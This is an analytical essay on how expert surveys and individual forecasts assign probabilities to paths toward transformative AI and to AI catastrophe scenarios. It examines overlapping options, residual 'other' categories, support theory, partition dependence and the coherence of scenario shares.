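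The shares also depend on how the list divides the options. If Müller and Bostrom had split neural networks into two types, and everyone who ticked the original option had ticked both, neural networks would have had 79.2 out of 513.1, or 15.4% of the ticks. That is nearly double the 8.4% in the table, though nobody's opinion would have changed.

The reliable way to get probabilities is to ask respondents for them over mutually exclusive options. Müller and Bostrom did this elsewhere in the same questionnaire, when they asked about the effects of superintelligence. The form showed a running total in red until a respondent's answers added up to 100%.

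### Levels that contain one another

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 for probabilities, and received 164 complete responses. They defined transformative AI as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. They left the term out of the questionnaire and asked about "human tasks", meaning all the tasks that people are currently paid to do.

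Respondents forecast five scenarios. In the three "narrow" ones, AI systems can collectively do 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks at least as well as a typical person. In the two "broad" ones, a single system can do 90% or 99% of them. The broad scenarios are close to AGI, while the narrow ones are close to comprehensive AI services, Eric Drexler's idea that advanced AI could be many specialised systems that together do what people imagine one general system doing.

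For each scenario, respondents gave the number of years until its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Scenario | Median years to 10% | Median years to 50% | Median years to 90% | Mean years to 50% | Mean years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 22.0 | 75.4 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | 10 | 25 | 50 | 65.2 | 184.2 |
| 90% of tasks, broad | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 60.6 | 146.4 |
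| 99% of tasks, narrow | 25 | 50 | 99 | 78.1 | 174.8 |
| 99% of tasks, broad | 30 | 50 | 100 | 106.2 | 218.7 |

The five rows are levels rather than competing paths, and reaching some of them means reaching others. If one system can do 90% of tasks, then AI systems can collectively do 90% of tasks. If AI systems can collectively do 99%, they can also do 90%. So the 90% narrow scenario can't arrive later than the 90% broad one or the 99% narrow one.

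The medians follow this order, but the means don't. On average, respondents put the 90% narrow scenario later than the 90% broad one at both probabilities shown, and at the 90% probability they also put it later than the 99% narrow one. If the same people had answered every question consistently, the means would follow the order too, so either some respondents contradicted themselves or the means were taken over different sets of respondents.

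The second explanation is plausible because Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the calculation for that question. Somebody who answered 4,000 years for the narrow scenario and "never" for the broad one would add about 25 years to the first mean and nothing to the second, so the medians are safer figures than the means.

A single system that can do 90% of tasks makes both scenarios come true on the same day, so the narrow estimate of 25 years includes futures in which AGI arrives first. The gap between that estimate and the broad one of 32.5 years therefore doesn't show that services will probably arrive before AGI. Subtracting the broad probability for a given year from the narrow one gives the probability that, by that year, AI systems can collectively do 90% of tasks but no single system can.

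Gruetzemacher and colleagues also combined the individual forecasts into one. In this aggregate, the probability of the narrow scenario reaches 50% after about 25 years, in 2043. The probability of the broad scenario is then about 30%, assuming it rises linearly between the published points. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a probability of about 20% for a world of services without AGI in 2043.

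The probability that services *ever* get there before a single system is at least that 20%, but it could be as high as 100%. Two forecasters could give the same dates for the two scenarios and still disagree about this probability. One might expect services to lead by seven or eight years in every future, while the other expects a single system to reach both levels at once in most futures and services to lead by decades in the rest.

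The dates also depend on who answered. The 45 respondents from a conference on human-level AI gave earlier and less uncertain dates than the 119 from the two more general conferences.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues left a "50% broad" scenario out of their survey because they didn't think a broadly capable system that could do only half of human tasks was feasible. That assumption now looks wrong. A language model is a single system that can do some of the work in many occupations, and such a system may well pass 50% long before it reaches 90%. It would count toward the survey's narrow scenarios, but the results wouldn't show that one system was responsible.

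### Conditions rated one at a time

In a third approach, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey gathered raw material for scenarios by having respondents rate the likelihood and impact of several possible "conditions" under headings such as paradigm, generality and distribution. Kilian's *AI Alternative Futures*, the spreadsheet version of the survey, describes the purpose as a continuum of risk and likelihood, "not prediction". Its menu for respondents' familiarity with AI safety goes down to "unfamiliar", so the survey was not restricted to specialists.

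Under generality, the condition "high narrow" resembles the narrow scenarios of 2018. The survey's glossary, *Definitions for Conditions*, defines it as AI that is human-level or better across most tasks but remains specific to its domains, with comprehensive AI services as the model. AGI has its own condition, "high general", so its arrival would make "high narrow" false, whereas it would make Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 90% narrow scenario true. The closest counterpart to "high narrow" in their aggregate forecast for 2043 is the 20%. Comparing "high narrow" with the 50% would show a disagreement that might not exist.

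There are three conditions for the paradigm:

- the current paradigm can scale up to advanced capabilities, possibly including AGI;
- the current paradigm works, but only with additional methods, such as a hybrid approach;
- advanced AI requires an entirely new paradigm.

Kilian asked which paradigm *could* lead to high-level capabilities, and more than one could. He also told respondents that many of the conditions overlap. The answers could form a partition if they instead described the minimum needed for those capabilities.

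On the rating scale, "likely" means 61–90%, so someone who rates all three paradigms as likely gives them a total of at least 183%. Those ratings would fail the test for ranges in a partition, but they are coherent as a view about what could work. The bound on a union adds little because it only shows that the probability of at least one paradigm working is at least 61%, which each rating already implied. The labels are also inconsistent, since Kilian defined "very unlikely" as 0–10% on this scale and 5–20% on a second one.

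The paradigms have become harder to tell apart. The glossary lists "system two reasoning", the slow and deliberate kind, as an example of a new paradigm, and common sense reasoning as an addition to the current one. Today's reasoning models could therefore count as a new paradigm, an addition to the current one, or a continuation of the current one, so their success can't show whose ratings were right.

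Under the distribution conditions, advanced AI might be openly available, shared among leading companies or confined to one laboratory. These mostly exclude one another at any given moment, but all three could come true in turn. One laboratory could build the first system, its competitors could catch up within a year, and open copies could follow.

Ratings like these can help decide which scenarios are worth writing, but they can't support a claim that a new paradigm is, say, twice as likely as the current one.

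### How "current approaches" became "neural networks"

In the 2025 AAAI survey, 76% of those who answered the question doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Respondents chose which of the survey's themes to answer questions on. Just over 55% of the 475 respondents chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people. If 31% of respondents answered the AGI questions, the 76% would be about 112 people.

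AAAI's own report said the result suggested doubts about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient. This changed the result's meaning, because a paradigm can also improve through better algorithms, without more scale. News articles changed the claim further.

| Source | What respondents supposedly doubt | Does it follow from doubt about scaling current approaches? |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune (2025) | That "scaling up current approaches" will produce AGI | Yes, it is the same claim |
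| The Decoder, headline | That language models will achieve AGI | Only if this means scaling today's language models |
| eWeek's *Billions of Dollars Wasted?* | That AGI is realistic with existing transformer-based technologies | Largely, though "unrealistic" is stronger than "unlikely" |
| IBM's *Beyond big models* | That deep learning alone is enough for AGI | No |
| Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* | That neural networks alone are enough to match or surpass human intelligence | No |

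Forum posters have shortened this finding to the claim that three quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling up LLMs will lead to AGI. One of them acknowledges that the question was broader.

The narrower versions are mostly safe. Because LLMs are one of the current approaches, the probability that scaling some current approach is enough can't be lower than the probability that scaling LLMs is enough. Anyone who thinks the first is unlikely must therefore think the second is at least as unlikely. Fortune can fairly say that most respondents seem to agree with Yann LeCun, who told AFP that merely scaling up LLMs will not lead to human-level AI.

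The broader versions differ because "neural networks alone" includes neural networks that nobody has invented yet. Someone might give a 15% chance to scaling current approaches being enough and a 55% chance to some new kind of neural network being enough. She would belong to the 76%, but her probability that neural networks alone are enough would be at least 55%. LeCun's views are close to this. He rejects scaling as the route, but Scientific American reports that he has also called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning.

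The magazine also says that most AAAI members thought a "heavy dose" of symbolic AI necessary, and it may have drawn on a second result for this. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, and 24.8% said at least 75%. But human-level reasoning is not the same target as AGI, and it is unclear whether the percentage would refer to a system's code, computing time or number of components.

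It is even less clear that this result favours a rival to language models. Scientific American counts programming languages such as Python as symbolic, and describes a project called Program-Aided Language in which an LLM turns a problem into Python code, runs it and translates the answer back into ordinary language. By that standard, a language model that writes and runs programs is already neuro-symbolic. A respondent who thinks at least half of the techniques must be symbolic might expect this kind of scaffolding, and so might someone who thinks language models are the most likely path.

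The word "current" is another difficulty, because AAAI published its report in March 2025 and the respondents were judging the approaches of early 2025 or before. Anyone who now quotes the 76% in the present tense is applying it to methods the respondents had not seen. It is unclear whether those methods count as scaled-up versions of the old ones or as something new, which is the same problem of definition that affects the paradigm ratings.

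The AAAI result also doesn't show what respondents expected to work instead. A task force for the Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) held roundtables that February and March, at first with AAAI Fellows, where experts proposed and refined future directions for AI research. This is a good way to collect alternatives, but the report presents the ideas as its authors' own rather than the participants', so it doesn't show how many experts support each one.

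A single respondent who gives scaling a 20% chance of being enough for AGI can give it at most a 20% chance of getting there first. This limit applies only to the unconditional probability. Suppose she gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2040 and no chance after that, and some other approach a 10% chance of doing so first by 2040, leaving 70% for no AGI by then. She would be one of the sceptics in the survey, but if AGI arrives by 2040, her probability that scaling produced it is 20/30, or 67%.

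## A scenario survey that had to add up to 100%, and how the list of options changes the answers

The surveys above often let people agree with several options at once. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) instead asked for probabilities over an exhaustive list of ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The list doesn't cover paths to transformative AI, but like most lists of paths, it has a few named possibilities and a residual category for everything else.

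In August 2020 the survey went to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, who worked independently or at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. Of these, 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and give the probability of each scenario.

| Scenario | What happens | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
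| "Superintelligence" | A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Many AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | 16% |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future | 18% |
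| War | People fight a war that developments in AI made possible or worse | 26% with misuse |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war | 26% with war |
| Other scenarios | Anything else | 25% |

The descriptions rule out some overlaps. For instance, part 1 of "What failure looks like" excludes futures in which either of the first two scenarios also occurs. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that other overlaps remain. If someone deliberately released a hostile superintelligence, both "Superintelligence" and "misuse" would fit.

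The condition is also broader than it looks, because Clarke and colleagues counted a catastrophe as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AGI would have prevented if someone had built one. Clarke and colleagues had meant to include such cases, but they conceded that respondents might not have realised this, and one respondent remembered being unsure.

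If exactly one of the six entries must be true, each respondent's probabilities have to add up to 100%. The published means should total about 105% or more. Respondents gave an average of 25% to "other" and 49% to the three takeover scenarios combined, and war and misuse should add about 30% or more, because the mean for each of the five named scenarios is between 15% and 18%. The total is probably too high because Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each mean may come from a different set of people. The 26% for war and misuse looks like what was left after subtracting the 25% and the 49% from 100%. The medians total at most 82.5%, with 10% to 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other", but medians taken option by option need not add up to 100% even when everybody's answers do.

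### Even averages from uneven answers

With six options, an equal split gives each 16.7%. The averages for the named scenarios are so close to this that the respondents might have been guessing. They also reported low confidence, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6.

But their individual answers were far from even. Of the respondents, 64% gave a probability of 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and a quarter at or above 20%. The average distance from the mean was 13 percentage points. It would have been zero if everyone had split the probability equally, and about 28 if the respondents had fallen into six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario.

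Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which draws on the unpublished full paper, calls the result surprising. One might have expected war and misuse to rank higher, because they require less speculation about future technology than a hostile superintelligence and could destroy humanity before one exists. The post also notes that respondents tended to worry more about risks in their own field. Policy researchers assigned more probability to war and misuse, and technical researchers to failures of optimisation, with differences of roughly 10% versus 15%.

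So the averages are even at least partly because strong opinions cancel out. The list of options may also have made everyone's answers more similar, an effect psychologists have measured for decades.

### The missing branches of a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave students a tree for a car that fails to start. The tree had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, with detailed causes under each, and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch causes, and they had to make their estimates add up to 100.

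Two further groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. They read the same warning as the first group, that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Starting, ignition and mischief missing (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine missing (26 people) |
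|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other", if nothing were lost | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The branches missing from the first pruned group's tree had been worth 39% on the full tree, but "all other problems" rose by only 6.2 points, about a sixth of that. In the second group, the missing branches had been worth 53.3%, and "all other problems" rose by 14.9 points, or 28% of that. Most of the lost share went to the branches the students could still see, roughly in proportion to their original sizes. The students had in effect divided by the total, the mistake described above for ticks in a survey.

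Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did the same task. They gave "all other problems" 6.0% on the full tree and 21.5% on a pruned one, where it should have had 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing branches' share to "all other problems" and students with the same branches missing moved 16%, though the mechanics still failed to move more than half.

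Fischhoff and colleagues reported that adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but presenting one branch as two made it seem more important. People who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the shortfall. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). In the experiments, availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and ambiguity made the problem worse in some cases.

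The AI safety researchers gave "other" 25%, more than any named scenario, so they can't have ignored it. But the mechanics' results suggest that expertise alone would not have stopped them from setting it too low.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained such results by attaching probabilities to descriptions of events. Standard probability theory attaches them to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. In support theory, each description A has a support, s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

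P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory's main assumption is that unpacking a description, by naming the possibilities within it, usually increases its support. If A consists of the exclusive possibilities A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Suppose that a forecaster's support is 6 for language models, 3 for neuro-symbolic systems and 3 for brain emulation, and that these are the only paths. When she compares language models with "anything else", the vague phrase brings few rivals to mind and she gives it a support of only 4, so her probability for language models is 6/10, or 60%. When the question names both rivals and asks about all three paths at once, her probability for language models falls to 6/12, or 50%, even though she has learned nothing new.

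The theory also explains why separate questions often produce totals above 100%. If the forecaster compares each rival with "anything else", and this phrase now has a support of 7, each rival gets 3/(3 + 7), or 30%. Her three answers are then 60%, 30% and 30%, which add up to 120%. Psychologists call such judgments subadditive, because the probability of the whole is less than the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Wakker (2002), in *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method*, notes that the gap typically grows with the number of parts.

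Support theory has known exceptions. It implies that judged probabilities of two complementary possibilities add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report experiments with totals both above and below 100%. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking a category into untypical examples can make it seem less likely, apparently because people judge it by those weak examples. A survey that describes "other paths" as "organoids, genetic enhancement or anything else" might therefore get a lower figure than one that uses only the word "other".

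Tversky and Koehler found less subadditivity when people judged frequencies than when they judged the probability of a single case, so asking "how many out of 100" might reduce the problem. It can't fully solve it, because the fault-tree study asked for frequencies and still found large losses.

### The pull towards an equal split

The number of options also affects the answers. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued that people start by giving each of *n* options a probability of 1/*n* and then adjust too little for what they know. Their stated probabilities therefore depend on how the list divides the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found it in five studies, including one with experts in decision analysis, though it was weaker among people who knew more about the subject.

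This bias persists even when people have seen the true frequencies. In *Between Ignorance and Truth* (2006), Kelly See, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed people a series of coloured shapes and then asked how likely each colour or shape was. The answers fell between the frequencies people had seen and an equal split, with less bias among those who felt confident about what they had learned. Ulrich Sonnemann and colleagues reported in 2013 that the way outcomes were divided into contracts affected prices in prediction markets too.

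A simple model of the effect is

stated probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w*/*n*,

where *w* is the strength of the pull, between 0 and 1. A forecaster who believes that a path has a 40% chance, and whose *w* is 0.3, will state 33% on a list of six options (28 + 5) and 31% on a list of ten (28 + 3).

This model can't explain the fault-tree results by itself. A pruned tree has four entries, so estimates should be pulled towards 25%, which would put "all other problems" between 25% and its proper share of 44% or more. All three pruned groups put it below 25%. People must also have failed to think of the missing causes, or thought that a residual category should get a smaller share than a named one.

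The model allows a rough test of the AI survey. Under the model, no stated probability can be lower than *w*/*n*, so the 77% of respondents who gave at least one of the six scenarios 5% or less each have a *w* of at most 0.3. This suggests that the pull toward an equal split was moderate for most respondents, but the test depends on the model being right. A respondent might instead discard the scenarios she finds absurd and split the probability equally among the rest.

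If *w* was 0.3 for everyone, removing the pull toward an equal split would change the takeover scenarios' combined 49% only to 48.6%, and would raise "other" from 25% to 28.6%. The near-even averages are therefore not just a product of the list. But the list still affects the combined totals. If the survey had merged the three takeover scenarios into one, an equal split would have given takeover a quarter rather than a half, and the same people would have given it 41.5%. The survey's finding that AI takeover makes up about half of the danger therefore depends partly on listing takeover as three scenarios.

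### Two scenarios out of twenty-two

A probability calculated by counting scenarios depends on which scenarios are listed. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use "transformative AGI" for AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They list 22 scenarios for 2043, two with such AI and twenty without it. If every scenario is equally likely, the "neutral" probability of transformative AGI is 2/22, or about 9%.

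A different list could just as easily give the opposite result. It might have twenty scenarios in which AGI arrives, one for each company that could build it, and two in which it doesn't, one because it proves too hard and one because governments stop it. The neutral probability that AGI arrives would then be 20/22, or 91%.

Both figures rely on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes illustrated its flaw with a book of unknown colour. If we have no more reason to think the book is red than that it isn't, "red" gets 50%. By the same reasoning, "black" and "blue" also get 50% each, for a total of 150%.

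The principle of indifference works for a fair die because the six faces are physically alike, which justifies dividing the outcomes into six. AI scenarios such as "a pandemic delays the work" and "AGI arrives on time" have no such symmetry, so applying the principle to them requires some other reason to prefer one list of scenarios. Choosing the most detailed list doesn't help, because any scenario can be divided further, for example by date or country.

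Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their conclusion on the probabilities of ten necessary steps, rather than on the number of steps. They estimate each probability assuming the earlier steps have happened. Their estimates include 60% for inventing the algorithms, 40% for finding a way to make AGIs learn faster than people, and 16% for getting running costs below $25 an hour. Multiplying all ten gives 0.4%. They concede that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they argue that their steps allow for parallel routes and that the estimates are properly conditional.

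The number of entries matters differently here because the probabilities are multiplied. The essay divides the same route into ten steps in one place and about seven events in another. A careful forecaster would get the same product from either version. But if she makes every conditional probability a tenth too low, such as 63% instead of 70%, the final answer is multiplied by 0.9⁷, or 0.48, with seven events and by 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, with ten steps. If every probability were a tenth too high, the longer list would also exaggerate the result more.

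### How large should "other" be?

One way for a forecaster to estimate the probability of scenarios missing from her list is to look at what earlier lists left out. According to Clarke and colleagues, almost all the scenarios apart from "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. A list from 2015 might therefore have contained just "Superintelligence" and "other". Judging by the average answers in 2020, "other" should have had about 84% on that list. Most respondents had moved in this direction, with 69% saying that their probability for "Superintelligence" had fallen since they entered the field.

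This record consists of later opinions, because no catastrophe has happened to settle the question. For predictions about paths to transformative AI, the record depends on how specific a prediction must be to count as correct. Müller and Bostrom's list from 2012–13 included the ingredients of today's language models, but not language models themselves.

A forecaster with several past lists can combine their record with her own view by using a rule from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which Wakker derives from assumptions about rational decisions. For the residual category, it becomes

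new probability = (λ × prior probability + number of misses) / (λ + number of lists),

where a miss is a list that didn't name the eventual winner. The constant λ says how many observations her prior view is worth. If her prior is 15%, λ is 10 and two of four past lists missed, the result is (1.5 + 2)/14, or 25%. With λ at 2, it is (0.3 + 2)/6, or 38%.

The rule assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter and that different outcomes have no causes in common. Both assumptions are doubtful here. Recent lists may be better than old ones, and a breakthrough in cheap computing could help several paths at once. Four lists are also a very small sample, so the result depends heavily on the choice of λ.

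A related method, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If, among twelve past AI milestones, three approaches had produced exactly one each, the estimated chance that the next milestone comes from a new approach would be 3/12, or 25%. This figure also depends on which milestones and approaches someone chose to distinguish.

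A survey can also start with the residual by asking "Is the winning path on this list, yes or no?" The respondent then has to consider unlisted paths before she divides her 100% among the named ones. But with only two options, her answer is pulled towards 50%. In the model above, someone who believes that "other" deserves 20%, and whose *w* is 0.3, will give it 29% on this question and 19% on a list of six options.

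Asking the question both ways is therefore worthwhile. Her two answers differ by *w* × (1/2 − 1/6), so a gap of 10 points implies that *w* is 0.3. Removing the pull from either answer gives back 20%. Real answers would also contain noise, and she might remember her first answer when giving the second, so the calculation works better for the averages of two randomly chosen groups.

A third option is to split the residual, as Müller and Bostrom did when they separated methods known to at least one investigator from completely unknown ones. A forecaster could use four entries: a variation on a named path, a published idea that the list omits, an idea that somebody has but hasn't published, and an idea that nobody has had yet. Support theory predicts that the four will total more than a single "other" would. The higher total might correct an underestimate, as with the cars, or it might be too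 high.

Most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described to Clarke and colleagues had no public write-up, but at least a few were variations on the takeover scenarios already listed. These variations should have been counted under those scenarios, so part of the 25% reflects unclear boundaries between options rather than unknown dangers.

### Ideas that nobody has had

The last of those four entries raises a problem that better surveys can't solve. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fit their evidence well and were accepted by later scientists. His main examples come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, but this works only if the true theory is among the candidates. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

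A forecaster who rules out brain emulation and neuro-symbolic systems, and concludes that language models will reach transformative AI first, is also reasoning by elimination. She can't list the paths nobody has thought of, and she can't easily say what evidence to expect if one of them is going to get there first. This also makes it hard to update their combined probability when news arrives.

One reply, associated with the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is to compare only the named hypotheses. A forecaster can say that language models are three times as likely as neuro-symbolic systems without giving a number for "other". That ratio is enough to choose between research on the two, but it doesn't give the probability of either. They would have 75% and 25% if "other" had 0%, but 45% and 15% if "other" had 40%.

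Others object to the historical argument because science now has far more people and better instruments than in Darwin's time, so past failures may exaggerate the present risk. This objection has some force for AI, where a great many researchers are looking for alternatives. But many of them are working on variations of the same approach, which weakens the objection.

A more practical reply is to name broad categories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid assumptions about particular algorithms, and their one "opinionated" claim about technology is that transformative AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on semiconductor transistors. An algorithm nobody has yet imagined would still fall within that category. The deadline also makes unforeseen paths less likely, because they would have to be conceived, developed and scaled up before 2043. But broad categories are less useful to a safety researcher,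 who may need to know which algorithm the system uses.

### Asking which scenario comes closest

A survey does not need an "other" option if it asks which of several scenarios reality will most resemble. The Forecasting Research Institute asks this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops new cures for cancer.

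Apart from ties, every future is closest to just one of the three scenarios, so the options cover every outcome without overlapping. In the first results, which the institute published in late 2025, the average expert gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

The 23% covers every future that resembles the rapid scenario more than the moderate one, including futures in which AI transforms software and research but cures no cancers. The probability that everything in the rapid description comes true must be lower, and could be far lower.

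The boundaries also depend on the other scenarios. Suppose progress can be measured from 0 to 100, and the three descriptions sit at 20, 50 and 80. The boundaries are then halfway between them, at 35 and 65. A forecaster who thinks every level equally likely gives 35% to slow, 30% to moderate and 35% to rapid. If an editor makes the moderate scenario more impressive, moving it to 60, the boundaries shift to 40 and 70. Her answers become 40%, 30% and 30%, so rapid progress loses 5 points even though its description hasn't changed.

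Progress in AI doesn't lie on a single scale, so people may also disagree about which scenario is closest to what happened. If AI is superhuman at mathematics in 2030 but still can't tidy a kitchen, one judge may call that rapid progress and another moderate. LEAP deals with this by asking what share of its own panel will choose each scenario when the time comes. That gives the question a definite answer, but it makes the 23% an expected share of votes. An expert who is very uncertain about AI could answer 23% because she sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid". She could also answer 23% with little or no uncertainty about AI, because she is sure that 23% of the panel will choose it.

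The same approach could work for paths, with a question such as "Will the first transformative AI most resemble a scaled language model, a neuro-symbolic system or a brain emulation?" This would make it easier to classify hybrids, which are hard to place in other lists, since a mixture of transformer and state-space layers clearly resembles a language model most. But it would also count a wholly unforeseen paradigm under whichever named path it most resembled. A researcher deciding how much to prepare for surprises would still need a separate estimate of how closely the first transformative AI will resemble the best-matching path.

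## One researcher's four scenarios, and how to make rough numbers coherent

A forecaster can make sure that scenarios don't overlap by building them from a chain of yes-or-no questions. The AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis did this in autumn 2025 with three questions about language models, each of which applies only if the answer to the one before is no:

1. Are the leading language models already generally intelligent?
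2. Can the language-model paradigm still lead to AGI?
3. Can language models at least automate the research that improves language models?

| Scenario | Answers | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already Awake | Yes | Progress continues smoothly to superintelligence | 5% |
| Impending Awakening | No, yes | Models become AGI in a sudden jump | 10% |
| Sleepwalking Singularity | No, no, yes | Models speed up their own development and end up powerful but strange, without becoming AGI | 5% |
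| Dead to the World | No, no, no | People remain the bottleneck in AI research | 80% |

The names come from Ruthenis's impression that language models are sleepwalking. He thinks they match a problem to similar ones from their training and don't look at the problem in front of them. His evidence is that new models kept failing simple trick questions, such as subtracting 9.11 from 9.9, even as they mastered much longer tasks. He also thought no model had yet produced a truly new idea. He admits he can't define "innovation" precisely, which would make a bet on his questions hard to settle.

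A sleepwalking model might still automate AI research because much of that research is easy to check. If a benchmark score shows whether an experiment worked, a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the successes.

The scenarios describe what language models can do, so they are closer to "would suffice" than to "gets there first". Ruthenis gives language models a 15% chance (5% + 10%) of being enough for AGI. This is an upper limit on their chance of reaching it first, because he thinks somebody may find a better paradigm sooner even in those futures. The limit for transformative AI is higher, because a Sleepwalking Singularity might change the world without AGI. Adding its 5% gives 20%, which matches the chance of language models becoming transformative that he gave in his comment on Zvi's post.

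### The answers that the shares imply

These shares imply a probability of yes for each question. For the first, whether today's models are already generally intelligent, it is 5%. A no leaves 95%, of which Impending Awakening has 10 points, so the probability for the second question is 10/95, or about 10.5%. A second no leaves 85%, so the probability for the third is 5/85, or about 5.9%.

Ruthenis might not give these answers if someone asked him the questions directly. He says he won't stand by the exact numbers, which illustrate words like "most" and "implausible". He expects that probabilities assigned question by question would differ moderately from them.

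Ruthenis explains that his 80% covers both Dead to the World and the weaker variants of Sleepwalking Singularity, in which models automate their own research but the result is disappointing. The 5% covers only the more dramatic variants. His figures add up to 100%, but they divide the possibilities slightly differently from the way his labels do.

This makes the answer to the third question very uncertain. If the weak variants have *x* of the 80 points, the answer is (5 + *x*)/85, which is 5.9% when *x* is zero and 23.5% when *x* is 15. Ruthenis also says he would bet against sleepwalking models automating their own research, which suggests an answer below 50% and an *x* below 37.5. His numbers don't narrow it further. A fourth question, about whether the automated research leads to anything powerful, would give the weak variants their own entry.

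### Evidence from 2026

Ruthenis based the pace of progress in Already Awake on a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, who gave a 15% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the start of 2029 and a 45% chance by the start of 2033. In 2026, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised the probability for the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%.

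That can't be compared with the lower figure of 20% that Ruthenis gives to automation *ever* happening through language models, because the 80% is mislabelled. If the weak variants account for 15 percentage points, he gives a 35% chance to language models automating their own research at some point, and both forecasts could be reasonable.

The new forecast also doesn't favour Already Awake over Sleepwalking Singularity. Redwood Research expects the strongest near-term progress on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and Ruthenis would expect a sleepwalking model to do well on those tasks.

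Actual research has sped up less. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and later about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is compatible with all four scenarios, since Ruthenis expects language models to help researchers a great deal even in Dead to the World. If such a speed-up were twice as likely in the other three scenarios as in Dead to the World, the odds of those three against Dead to the World would move from 20:80 to 40:80, and their combined probability would rise from 20% to 33%. If it were equally likely in all four, the probabilities would not change.

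In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo similarly moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its arrival would be hard to reconcile with Dead to the World, in which models can't reliably complete any task on their own. But Kokotajlo's revised forecast is much weaker evidence against that scenario than an actual automated coder would be.

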